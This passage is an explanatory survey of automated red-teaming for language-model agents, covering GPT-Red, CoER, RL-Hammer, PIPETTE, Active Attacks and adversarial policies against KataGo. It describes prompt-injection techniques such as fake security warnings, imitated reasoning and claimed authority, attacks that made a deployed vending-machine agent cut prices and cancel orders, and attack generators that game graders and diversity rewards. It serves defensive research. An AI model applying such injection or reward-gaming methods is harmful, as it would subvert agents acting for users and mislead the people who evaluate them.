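Some fixes do not change the agent's weights. A record of a successful attack can show that a monitor missed it, or that the agent's safety instructions did not cover it. For the office agent, the quickest fix might be to require the user's confirmation before any deletion, as Atlas does before it sends an email or completes a purchase. OpenAI can also copy techniques from real attacks and feed them into the same loop.

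OpenAI describes how the loop works but gives no attack success rates from before and after the retraining, so its account doesn't show how much the loop helps. The company expects that prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never be fully solved.

### How GPT-Red trains

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, extends self-play to many kinds of task and many target agents. Wallace and colleagues set out each iteration in seven steps:

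1. The system selects a task, with its conversation and files, and one of the target agents.
2. It selects the place where the attack will go, usually a tool response, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the target delete a directory. GPT-Red also receives some background, such as the user's last message.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the target, revises it as often as its budget allows and submits a final version. The system discards the trial runs.
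4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack and the task are valid. An invalid attack earns zero.
5. The system inserts the attack and lets the target continue from that point.
6. It scores whether the attack succeeded and whether the target completed its original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates GPT-Red and the target.

The trial runs in step 3 make better use of a limited number of queries. In a separate test with a prompted attacker, repeatedly revising one attack succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts, especially when the attacker had many queries.

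Wallace and colleagues made most of the attack tasks by taking ordinary tasks from the training of OpenAI's models, such as web research, coding and reading email, and interrupting them so that GPT-Red could alter something. For example, a request to summarise unread mail becomes an attack task when GPT-Red can rewrite the body of one email. The attacks therefore cover much the same range of work as the agent's normal training, and new ordinary tasks can be turned into attack tasks in the same way.

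GPT-Red may edit only a single region. It might rewrite part of a web page, for example, but it cannot change how the search tool works or edit the file containing the user's standing instructions. Some tasks also limit the length or format of the attack. When GPT-Red replaces an image that the target needs, the new image must keep the facts required for the original task, because without them the target would fail even if it resisted the attack.

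The zero reward for invalid attacks matters because the easiest way to win is often to change something a real attacker could not reach. In jailbreak tasks, the checks also reject attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a translation, since the target's answer would add nothing.

Some false failures are harder to exclude. In one example, the target's instructions banned symbols and pictograms, so an attacking model asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say that their attackers commonly exploit ambiguities like this. Training on such a case would teach the target to avoid Chinese rather than to resist attacks, so grading errors can harm the agent as well as inflate the generator's score.

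### Why GPT-Red needs many targets

In preliminary experiments with a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that using many targets, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, encouraged the attacker to look for each target's weaknesses. They trained an early version of the attacker against nine frozen models, then tried the attacks it had found for one model on the other eight. Many did not work, which suggests the attacker had tailored them to the model it found them on.

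Letting the targets learn also helped. The attacker's success rate rose, dipped when the target learned to resist its current approach, and rose again when the attacker found another. Early in training, the attacker made crude attempts to override the target's instructions, and its attacks later became more elaborate. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the target, so it does not seem to have been cycling through the same strategies. When only the attacker trained, it did well mainly against the target it had trained on and was more likely to repeat its attacks.

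For the final run, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against a range of OpenAI's earlier models up to GPT-5.5. The run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 production model. They also mixed in ordinary training tasks so that GPT-Red would keep following instructions and stay honest.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, then used the finished model to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. GPT-5.6, the released model that OpenAI wanted to protect, was not one of the models GPT-Red trained against. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that outsiders cannot use the skills it has learned.

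### What GPT-Red achieved

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| New attacks on GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a public competition | GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, people in 13% |
| Fake-reasoning attacks | GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections in competition scenarios | Under 4% succeeded against GPT-5.6 |
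| Attacks and scenarios kept out of GPT-5.6's training | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| Human-written attacks from the competition | GPT-5.6 resisted all of them |

The 84% measures GPT-Red's strength against an older model, GPT-5.1, which had received substantial robustness training but not with attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors. OpenAI began using those predecessors in training with GPT-5.2, according to the technical paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement.

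In a fake-reasoning attack, the planted text imitates the target's private reasoning, so the target may treat the attacker's instructions as conclusions it has already reached. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this class of attack. The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% is strong evidence that training can fix a serious weakness once a generator has found it. But the test attacks came from an attacker specialising in this class, so the result provides little evidence about classes nobody has found yet.

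A failure rate of 0.05% is one in 2,000 attempts. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need about 1,400 tries for a 50% chance of causing at least one failure, which is not many for an automated system. But the failures probably cluster in particular scenarios, which would make some scenarios much easier to attack and others much harder.

GPT-Red also succeeded against a deployed agent. OpenAI gave it a description and a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red worked out attacks in the simulation, then used them to make the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results.

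### Testing on what the agent has not seen

Good results on attacks similar to the training data could just mean that the agent has memorised their style. Wallace and colleagues therefore kept several kinds of material out of GPT-5.6's training. For one test, they ran a set of GPT-Red's attacks repeatedly against a target model and ranked the attacks by how often they worked. GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half and was tested on the stronger half.

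They also held back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which an agent works with files and software tools. During training, GPT-5.6's resistance on all of this material rose to between just over 50% and 89%. The scoring has some errors, so even a perfect agent might not reach 100%.

This is good evidence that the training taught the agent more than a list of known attacks. Splitting attacks by strength tests whether the agent can handle harder examples from the same generator, and the coding tasks test whether its resistance carries over to a different kind of work. Neither tests the agent against an attacker with a different style. On some of the held-out material, nearly half the attacks still succeeded.

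OpenAI also checked that GPT-5.6 had not become robust by doing less, by testing its general capabilities and giving it legitimate requests designed to reveal unnecessary refusals. It reports that normal capabilities were unaffected, but its announcement gives no figures for these checks. The equivalent for the office agent would be to measure its benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks it completes when nobody is attacking, and to include genuine requests to delete folders among those tasks.

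OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used its latest internal attackers to test the model's resistance to jailbreaks.

### Combining all three routes

Zhang and colleagues' system, CoER, uses imitation, reinforcement and joint training in turn, which makes it possible to compare what each contributes. Its generator can plant several attacks during one task and adapt each to the agent's earlier responses. Training has three stages:

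1. The generator imitates successful attacks by stronger models.
2. The generator and the agent train together by reinforcement. Each faces both current and past versions of the other, whereas in ARLAS only the agent meets past opponents.
3. The saved generators attack two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The agent then imitates the runs in which those models completed the task safely.

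| Qwen3.5 agent, nine billion parameters | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed safely under adaptive attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.3% | 39.6% | 77.9% |
| Reinforcement on fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% | 75.6% |
| Joint training, current opponents only | 28.1% | 52.9% | 80.0% |
| Joint training, current and past opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% | 79.2% |
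| All three stages | 0.2% | 76.2% | 80.5% |

Joint training helped, but most of the improvement came from imitating stronger models at the end. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues varied the agent's starting point and the attacks that the stronger models faced in the demonstrations, while keeping the amount of data the same.

| Starting point for imitation | Demonstrations under fixed attacks | Demonstrations under the trained generators |
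|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.0% of attacks succeeded | 6.0% |
| Jointly trained model | 9.0% | 0.25% |

Imitation under fixed attacks, without joint training, left 15.0% of attacks succeeding, a lower rate than with joint training alone. Adding joint training improved the result by giving the agent a better starting point and by supplying attacks that led to more useful demonstrations. The very low final rate applies only to Zhang and colleagues' own attacker. On an outside benchmark where GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks, 14.1% still succeeded.

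*CoDeL* (2026) also trains an agent against an evolving attacker. Its attacker uses tree search, and the training includes clean tasks as well as attacked ones.

CoER's last stage depends on having a better model to copy. The small agent learned from GLM-5.2, which fell for only 0.4% of the same adaptive attacks before any of this training. A company training the most capable model available may have no such teacher. It could still train its model to imitate that model's own occasional successes, as Markasserithodi and colleagues did with refusals, but only for attacks that the model sometimes resists.

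## Why do generators repeat a few exploits, and what does that cost?

A generator rewarded for success gets the same reward the hundredth time it uses an exploit as it did the first time. Generators therefore tend to settle on a few outputs or techniques, which researchers call mode collapse. The developer then learns about only a few of the agent's weaknesses, and an agent trained on the results may learn to resist only those.

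### How a small head start grows

Suppose two kinds of email always make the office agent delete the contracts folder, and everything else fails. The generator writes a fake security warning 10% of the time and a polite request 1% of the time. It keeps a score for each option, and a higher score means a higher probability. A policy-gradient step changes each score by:

change in score = step size × probability × (reward − average reward)

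The average reward is 0.11. With a step size of 1, the warning's score rises by 0.10 × 0.89 = 0.089 and the polite request's by 0.01 × 0.89 = 0.0089. The two emails work equally well, but the warning gains ten times as much because the generator wrote it ten times as often. The higher score makes the generator write the warning even more often, so the gap keeps growing.

| Generator's overall success rate | Fake warnings | Polite requests |
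|---|---|---|
| 11% (start) | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 48.2% | 1.8% |
| 99% | 98.6% | 0.4% |

These figures treat all failing emails as one option and assume many small steps. The polite request ends up rarer than it started, although it never stopped working. By then, 92% of groups of eight contain only successes, so GRPO makes no update from them and nothing makes the polite request more common again. A KL penalty, if developers keep one, would keep the two near their original ten-to-one ratio.

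Ethan Perez and colleagues reported an early example of this problem in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). Their generators trained by reinforcement learning drew the most offensive replies from a chatbot, but the generators' questions became more alike when the KL penalty was weaker. Slingshot's short commands are a later example.

### RL-Hammer and the diversity rewards it gamed

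With Wen and colleagues' generator, RL-Hammer, each training run tended to settle on one pattern, but runs with different random seeds settled on different ones. This suggests that the choice of pattern depends largely on chance, because if one pattern had been far better than the rest, most runs should have settled on it. Some patterns were so uniform that an attacker could paste new goals into a fixed template without using the generator.

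RL-Hammer trains an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to write injections, using GRPO with no KL penalty. For each attacker's goal, the model writes eight versions of an injection and learns from the results. It trains against an easy target and a well-defended one together, and an attack that works on only one receives partial reward. An attacker trained only on the easy target overfitted to it and never succeeded against GPT-4o. Adding GPT-4o as a training target raised the success rate against that model to 98%.

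| Target model | Untrained Llama as attacker | RL-Hammer trained on that target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 83% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 72% |

These results come from InjecAgent, a benchmark that gives the agent only the tool the user needs and the tool the attacker wants. In AgentDojo, where the agent can use every tool in the environment, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the user gave the same instructions directly, GPT-4o carried them out only 63% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 40%, so RL-Hammer's success rates are closer to the maximum than they look.

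Wen and colleagues then added a reward for variety, trying four ways of measuring how similar two attacks are.

| Measure of similarity used in the reward | Similarity without the reward | Similarity with it | Attack success rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap in wording (BLEU) | 0.56 | 0.02 | 100% |
| Similarity of words in context (BERTScore) | 0.92 | 0.78 | 98% |
| Distance between sentence embeddings | 0.65 | 0.36 | 99% |
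| Opinion of a language model | 0.96 | 0.00 | 98% |

Each reward improved the diversity measure it targeted and barely reduced attack success. But when Wen and colleagues read the attacks, they found the same strategy repeated. The generator reduced overlap in wording by changing the letter case and swapping words. It changed the embedding, a list of numbers representing a text's meaning, by putting an irrelevant trivia question before the usual request. The language-model judge gave the attacks with trivia questions a similarity score of 0.01, so a judge that reads the whole text can also miss the repetition.

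### Novelty bonuses and sampling in proportion to reward

A novelty bonus of this kind is the most common remedy. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong et al., 2024) gives the generator extra reward for prompts unlike its earlier ones. According to *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), Beutel and colleagues (2024) also reward their generator for attacks that are effective and varied, using an embedding-based measure of attack style.

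Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, change the objective instead. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, and a generator can do that with a single exploit. A GFlowNet learns to write each attack with a probability proportional to a target value. Seanie Lee and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2025, and Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give its loss for an attack x:

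loss = (log p(x) + log Z − log R(x))²

R(x) = starting model's probability of x × e^(average harm / β)

Here p(x) is the generator's probability of writing x, and Z is a learned constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The loss is zero when p(x) equals R(x)/Z. The fake warning and the polite request do equal harm, so their target probabilities differ only by the starting model's ratio of ten to one. The trained generator would keep that ratio instead of letting it grow to about 250 to one. The best generator under a KL penalty has the same proportions, but this loss also allows training on stored attacks from earlier in the run, which helps the generator retain exploits it has already found.

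It helps much less with exploits the generator has not found. Yun and colleagues report that a GFlowNet attacker still concentrated on exploits that were easy to find. In their examples, it repeatedly generated slightly reworded prompts about how to find out where someone lives.

### Retraining the target so that old exploits stop paying

Active Attacks removes the reward for exploits the generator has already used:

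1. The generator attacks the target for a fixed number of steps, and the system saves every prompt that a classifier scores as drawing a harmful reply.
2. The target, under instructions to refuse, writes a refusal to each saved prompt, and fine-tuning teaches it to give those refusals without the instructions.
3. The generator returns to its starting weights with an empty memory, then attacks the retrained target.

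The reset in step 3 matters because a generator that has specialised in one exploit may be slow to find others. After about five rounds, the prompts stopped becoming more varied. Retraining added 78 minutes, or about 6%, to a 22.5-hour run.

Yun and colleagues compared methods by how well training on their attacks protected chatbots. They fine-tuned four small chatbots to refuse 1,024 prompts from each method, then attacked the fine-tuned chatbots with prompts from all the methods.

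| Source of the prompts used in safety training | Average share of attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| No safety training | 39.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 81.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 82.9% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.7% |

The novelty bonus made almost no difference, while retraining the target removed nearly all the remaining failures. The two best methods, GFlowNet and Active Attacks, were also tested against each other. GFlowNet's attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time on a chatbot trained with Active Attacks, while attacks from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time on a chatbot trained with GFlowNet's. Yun and colleagues describe this as a gain of more than 400 times, but the two figures come from different attackers against different chatbots, not from one method before and after a change.

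The prompts also helped other models. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on prompts collected against a 1.5-billion-parameter chatbot raised its resistance to 99.3%, compared with 70.5% for GFlowNet's prompts. But the main experiments used the same classifier to reward the generator and to score the final test, so neither the generator's training nor the test would reveal a kind of harm that the classifier misses. The fine-tuned model kept its scores on six general benchmarks, but none of them tests for needless refusals.

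Yun and colleagues also found that prompts could look varied by embedding distance even when nearly all of them fell under a few kinds of harm, so they measured variety by the classifier's categories, such as privacy or hate. That measure suits a chatbot, where the developer wants to know which harmful topics the model will help with. Every attack on the office agent's contracts folder has the same goal, so the categories would not help there. The developer needs to vary the method of persuasion or deception instead.

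### Counting techniques

Damianakis and Psounis measure variety with a fixed list of 34 techniques for building an injection, such as claiming authority, framing the request as fiction or switching language. Their system, AutoPI, prompts a language model, with no training, to write an attack for each of 132 finer variants of these techniques, then rewrites the attacks that fail. To compare attackers, they had another language model label the techniques in the successful attacks without telling it which attacker had written each attack.

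The attacker from *Climbing the Hill* was trained with reinforcement learning against increasingly robust targets. With equal compute, it broke 84% of AgentDojo scenarios on a Qwen model, while AutoPI's full sweep broke 43%. But the sweep's successes covered 31 of the 34 techniques, compared with 21 for the trained attacker even in a longer run. More than 99% of the trained attacker's successes included a claim of authority.

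Two AutoPI settings that don't differ in training show the same trade-off between success rate and variety. With 529 attempts per scenario, refining one strong template broke 67% of scenarios using 20 techniques, while trying the whole list broke 43% using 31 techniques.

The list favours AutoPI somewhat, because the same researchers wrote it and AutoPI uses it to guide its search. When each attacker was measured on 98 successes, AutoPI's lead over its best competitor shrank, with 22.9 techniques against 20.4. By embedding distance, which does not depend on the list, that competitor matched or beat AutoPI over the full set of scenarios. The evidence that the trained attacker is narrow is stronger, because it covered only 16.5 techniques in the equal-sample comparison.

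An attacker that misses working exploits can make an agent look safer than it is. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker could use only one technique, disguising planted text as part of the conversation's structure, the model withstood it in 36%. The general attacker could also have used that technique, so it missed many attacks that would have worked.

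Google DeepMind reportedly now rewards its attacker for new techniques rather than new wordings. OpenAI addresses the same problem by training GPT-Red against many targets.

### Do more successful attacks make better training data?

Mode collapse could also harm the agent that trains on the generator's attacks. He and colleagues saw signs of this in a pilot for their work on task alignment. They trained a small Qwen agent on standard attack templates, then added attacks from RL-Hammer, most of which resembled two of the templates. Averaged over all the unseen templates, the attack success rate fell from 33.3% without training to 19.6%, but on one unseen family of attacks it rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

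The same group tested the question more directly in *PIPETTE*, using RL-Hammer and PISmith. PISmith is Yin and colleagues' generator, which has the variety bonus and gives extra weight to rare successes. It is clearly the stronger attacker. When both were trained on the same 100 question-answering examples, PISmith succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-8B 87% of the time and RL-Hammer 48%. Training PISmith on 300 examples from three kinds of task raised its rate to 99%.

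He and colleagues ran both generators on 560 tasks from AgentDyn, a benchmark of multi-step shopping, coding and everyday tasks. Against a four-billion-parameter Qwen agent, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and produced 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then retrained the agent on each collection of attacks and tested it on 40 AgentDojo tasks against three unseen attacks. One was a fixed set that imitates the formatting of a conversation, and the other two were searches that revised each attack up to about 250 times. The table gives the success rate of the most successful attack and includes results for PIPETTE's own generator.

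| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama, reinforcement | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Training on PISmith's attacks gave a less robust agent than training on RL-Hammer's in three of the four settings, but most of the evidence comes from the top row. There, the strongest attack succeeded on 19 of the 40 tasks after PISmith's training and on 11 after RL-Hammer's. If the tasks were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 15. The other three rows differ by only one or two tasks, at 2.5 percentage points per task, and in one of them the agent trained on PISmith's attacks was more robust. The 40 tasks are also unusually vulnerable, because He and colleagues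 chose tasks on which fixed attacks had already broken the undefended Qwen agent.

This shows that a generator's success rate is not a safe guide to the value of its attacks for training, but not that PISmith's attacks are generally worse. The training method mattered at least as much. Switching the Qwen agent from reinforcement to imitation on PISmith's attacks cut the attack success rate from 47.5% to 12.5%. But the Llama agent completed 40.2% of ordinary tasks before training and only about 16% after imitation on either existing collection, so some attacks may have failed because the agent had become less capable.

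### PIPETTE's dictionary of strategies

He and colleagues suspect that both generators reused a few strategies across many tasks. PISmith's variety bonus measures how unpredictable each next word is, so a generator can earn it by choosing between synonyms. The bonus also shrinks once attacks start to work. To reward new strategies, PIPETTE needs a measure that ignores wording, and it builds one in stages:

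1. A language model reads each successful attack and explains, without mentioning the particular task, how the text diverts the agent.
2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a list of numbers.
3. An algorithm called dictionary learning finds 32 basic strategies, such that adding a few of them together in the right amounts approximately reproduces each explanation.
4. A language model names and describes each basic strategy, using the explanations closest to it.

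The algorithm in stage 3 minimises:

½ × (squared reconstruction error) + α × (sum of the absolute weights)

The second term penalizes explanations that use many strategies, so near-identical attacks end up sharing the same few. The strategies that emerged included pretending that the user's task is already finished and presenting the attacker's request as an item on the agent's to-do list.

When the generator produces a new attack, the system finds the strategies that best reproduce its explanation and shows five of them to a grading model. The grader rates how fully they account for the attack, on a scale that the system converts to run from 0 to 1. The generator then earns:

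coverage reward = (1 if the attack succeeded, otherwise 0) × (1 − how well the dictionary explains it)

Changing the letter case or adding a trivia question should earn no reward, because neither changes how the attack works. Failed attacks also earn no reward, so the generator can't get rewarded for writing nonsense.

Every 25 steps, the system rebuilds the dictionary from all earlier strategies plus any successful attacks that the old dictionary explained poorly. The generator could find one new strategy and repeat it indefinitely if the dictionary were fixed, or return to strategies it had used before if the dictionary were built only from recent attacks.

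PIPETTE calculates separate advantages for success and coverage, then adds them with weights of 1 and 0.5. This keeps the generator learning after its attacks start to work. Suppose six emails to the office agent all succeed, five of them fake warnings with a coverage reward of 0.1 and one a polite request with 0.8. The success advantages are all zero, so ordinary GRPO would change nothing. The coverage advantages are about 2.2 for the polite request and −0.4 for each warning, so the generator shifts towards the polite request. The generator must still write a polite request occasionally, and PIPETTE helps by keeping an entropy bonus like PISmith's.

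PIPETTE's generator broke 70.5% of training tasks on the Qwen agent and 41.1% on the Llama agent, more than either rival generator, and agents trained on its attacks did best in all four settings. After training on these attacks, the Qwen agent still failed on eight of the 40 tasks with reinforcement learning, but on only one with imitation learning.

### Is narrow coverage the cause?

He et al. tested their explanation by building dictionaries from each generator's attacks at successive points in training and measuring how well the dictionaries explained the unseen conversation-imitating attacks. On the Qwen agent, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE's rose to about 0.60. On the Llama agent, the scores were about 0.35 and 0.77.

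PISmith's score stagnated or fell, even though each dictionary used all the attacks collected so far and a growing collection can't lose a strategy. He and colleagues suggest that frequent strategies may have crowded rare ones out of the dictionary. If so, the score partly reflects how often a generator repeats itself, not only how many strategies it has found. The researchers also have not checked the grading model against human labels.

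The generators differed in other ways too. PIPETTE's generator drew 12 tasks at each of its 250 training steps, while the other two drew four, so it had more chances to break each task and to learn what different tasks required. He et al. acknowledge differences in dataset size and sampling, and say they have not shown that low coverage is the only cause. Training agents on equal numbers of attacks from the same tasks, while varying only the number of strategies, would better isolate the effect of coverage.

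### Training individual tokens

The other half of PIPETTE is meant to harden the agent without making it worse at ordinary work. The agent first learns to check, before each tool call, whether the latest tool output contains instructions and whether every planned call serves the user's request. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and a judge model adds a smaller reward for making the checks.

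To show the agent where an attempt went wrong, PIPETTE adds a score for each token, using the fact that the developer knows exactly which text is the attack. It takes an action the agent has already written and calculates the probability of each token under two extra instructions, one to ignore the planted text and one to obey it:

token score = log(probability when told to ignore the attack / probability when told to obey it)

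Suppose the office agent writes "delete" in a tool call. If that token has a probability of 1% under the instruction to ignore the attack and 60% under the instruction to obey it, its score is about −4.1. A token from the summary with probabilities of 30% and 10% under the same two instructions scores about 1.1. The system subtracts the average score from each token's score, limits the result to between −2 and 2, multiplies it by 0.1 and adds it to the advantage for the whole attempt. If the average is zero, this lowers the advantage by 0.2 for "delete" and raises it by 0.11 for the summary token.

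Adding any instruction changes the form of the prompt, which could make some tokens more probable whatever the instruction says. Using both instructions should cancel out most of this effect because they quote the attack in the same format. The score applies only once the planted text has appeared, and a quarter of the training tasks contain no attack.

| Training of the Qwen agent on PIPETTE's attacks | Conversation-imitating attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under those attacks | Tasks completed with no attack |
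|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Reward for the whole attempt | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With the two checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With the checks and token scores | 1.4% | 58.1% | 65.0% |

Nearly all the reduction in successful attacks came from ordinary reinforcement on PIPETTE's attacks. The checks mainly helped the agent finish its task while under attack, and the token scores mainly improved its performance on ordinary tasks. The final agent completed three more of the 97 ordinary test tasks than the untrained one, which supports the claim that PIPETTE preserved performance on ordinary tasks, but not that it improved it.

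### Results for the full system

He and colleagues also used the same 40 vulnerable tasks and the two searches to compare the full system with existing defences that train the agent.

| Agent | Defence | Tree search succeeded | Genetic search succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | None | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
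| | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | None | 40.0% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | Built-in training only | 50.0% | 92.5% | 50.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 49.5% |

Under genetic search, the number of broken tasks on GPT-OSS fell from 37 to four, a drop far too large to attribute to the small sample. PIPETTE also did well on ordinary tasks, staying within about one percentage point of every undefended agent, while both competing defences lost around ten. However, when attacked during the searches, the Qwen3.6 agent completed 87.5–90% of user tasks with PIPETTE, compared with 97.5% without a defence.

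Both searches used an attacking model with only four billion parameters, and He and colleagues expect that a larger budget might break more tasks. AgentDyn and AgentDojo have no tasks in common, but they share some tools and some similar attacker goals. The training therefore carried over to new tasks and new searches, but within fairly similar office work.

PIPETTE runs its generator once, against the original agent. He and colleagues suspect that a restarted generator would succeed against the hardened agent too rarely to learn from its successes. A single run cannot reveal weaknesses that appear only after retraining, and they leave repeated rounds to future work.

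## Does a hardened agent withstand an attacker it has never met?

Training an agent on a generator's attacks usually makes it resist those attacks. Real attackers will use others, so a developer also has to test the trained agent on attacks that differ from the training data. A good result on very different attacks is stronger evidence that the agent will withstand a new attacker than a good result on similar ones.

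### A ladder of tests

Suppose the office agent has learned to resist one generator's fake security warnings, which always arrived by email. Its developer could then run five tests, listed from weakest to strongest.

| What is new | Example | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Fake security warnings phrased differently | The agent has not just memorised the training texts |
| Technique | Polite requests, or text that imitates the agent's reasoning | Its resistance covers more than one kind of trick |
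| Environment | Attacks planted in calendar entries or code | Its resistance does not depend on where the text appears |
| Generator | A model trained against the finished agent | That amount of training did not produce a reliable attack |
| People | A public competition with prizes | Many people with their own ideas rarely or never succeeded |

Tests of wording, technique and environment can use attacks written in advance, which will hit the agent's remaining weaknesses only by luck, whereas a newly trained generator searches for them. Human attackers come last because they may think of something no generator would write, but they are not always stronger. GPT-Red, for example, easily beat human competitors at attacking GPT-5.1.

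A failure on any of these tests proves a weakness exists, but a pass is evidence only about attackers with similar skill and budgets. GPT-5.6's held-out tests used new tasks but the same generator, and PIPETTE's agents faced new searches in fairly similar office work. Neither result shows what a generator trained against the finished agent would find. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attackers got past many published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

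### Attacking a superhuman Go program

The clearest long-run test comes from the board game Go, in which players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Each attacker played only legal moves against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's neural network about any position but could not see the weights. It started against early, weak versions and moved to stronger ones as it began to win.

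The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing whenever a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

Another attacker, trained against the patched version of KataGo, found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often that estimate fell only one move before the capture. This cyclic attack won 95.7% of games even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

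The attacker lost to amateur Go players, and training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. A Go expert on the team learned the attacker's strategy from its game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which the trick was already under way. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against a version that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version. The retrained attacker won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing a ring.

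### Three defences against newly trained attackers

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was the developer's own, which had continued to add practice positions to KataGo's training. The second alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to resist the latest attacker and training the attacker to beat the updated KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

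They trained at least one new attacker against each defended program.

| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, attacker trained separately | Cyclic | 512 | 81% |
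| Nine rounds, attacker from the final round | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates are not directly comparable because KataGo is harder to beat when it examines more positions. In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This was a new kind of exploit, and finding it took 6% as much computing power as training the program it beat.

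Tests against old attackers would have missed all of this, because the program that went through nine rounds lost only a few per cent of its games against every attacker from the earlier rounds.

### Why patching did not close the class

People see the cyclic attacks as the same trick and find each about as easy to defend against as the others. The new attackers changed the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. Each defended program had learned to handle rings like those in its training, but this skill did not carry over smoothly to the new ones.

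KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might use local patterns to evaluate whether a group is safe, which would fail on large rings. The vision transformer also lost to cyclic attacks, so the convolutional design cannot be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. Training a program only against itself may never expose its errors in evaluating rings, because the opponent makes the same errors. PAIRED's two agents can lack the same skill for a similar reason.

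Computing power was another obstacle. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them, so the program trained against only a few. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program fully robust, and they suggest looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less computing power.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. The original cyclic attacker had won 97% at 4,096 positions against an undefended KataGo.

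### What carries over to language models

A game-playing program can beat every attacker it has faced and still lose most of its games to the next one. The main lesson for developers of language-model agents, such as office agents, is to test the finished agent by training a new generator against it.

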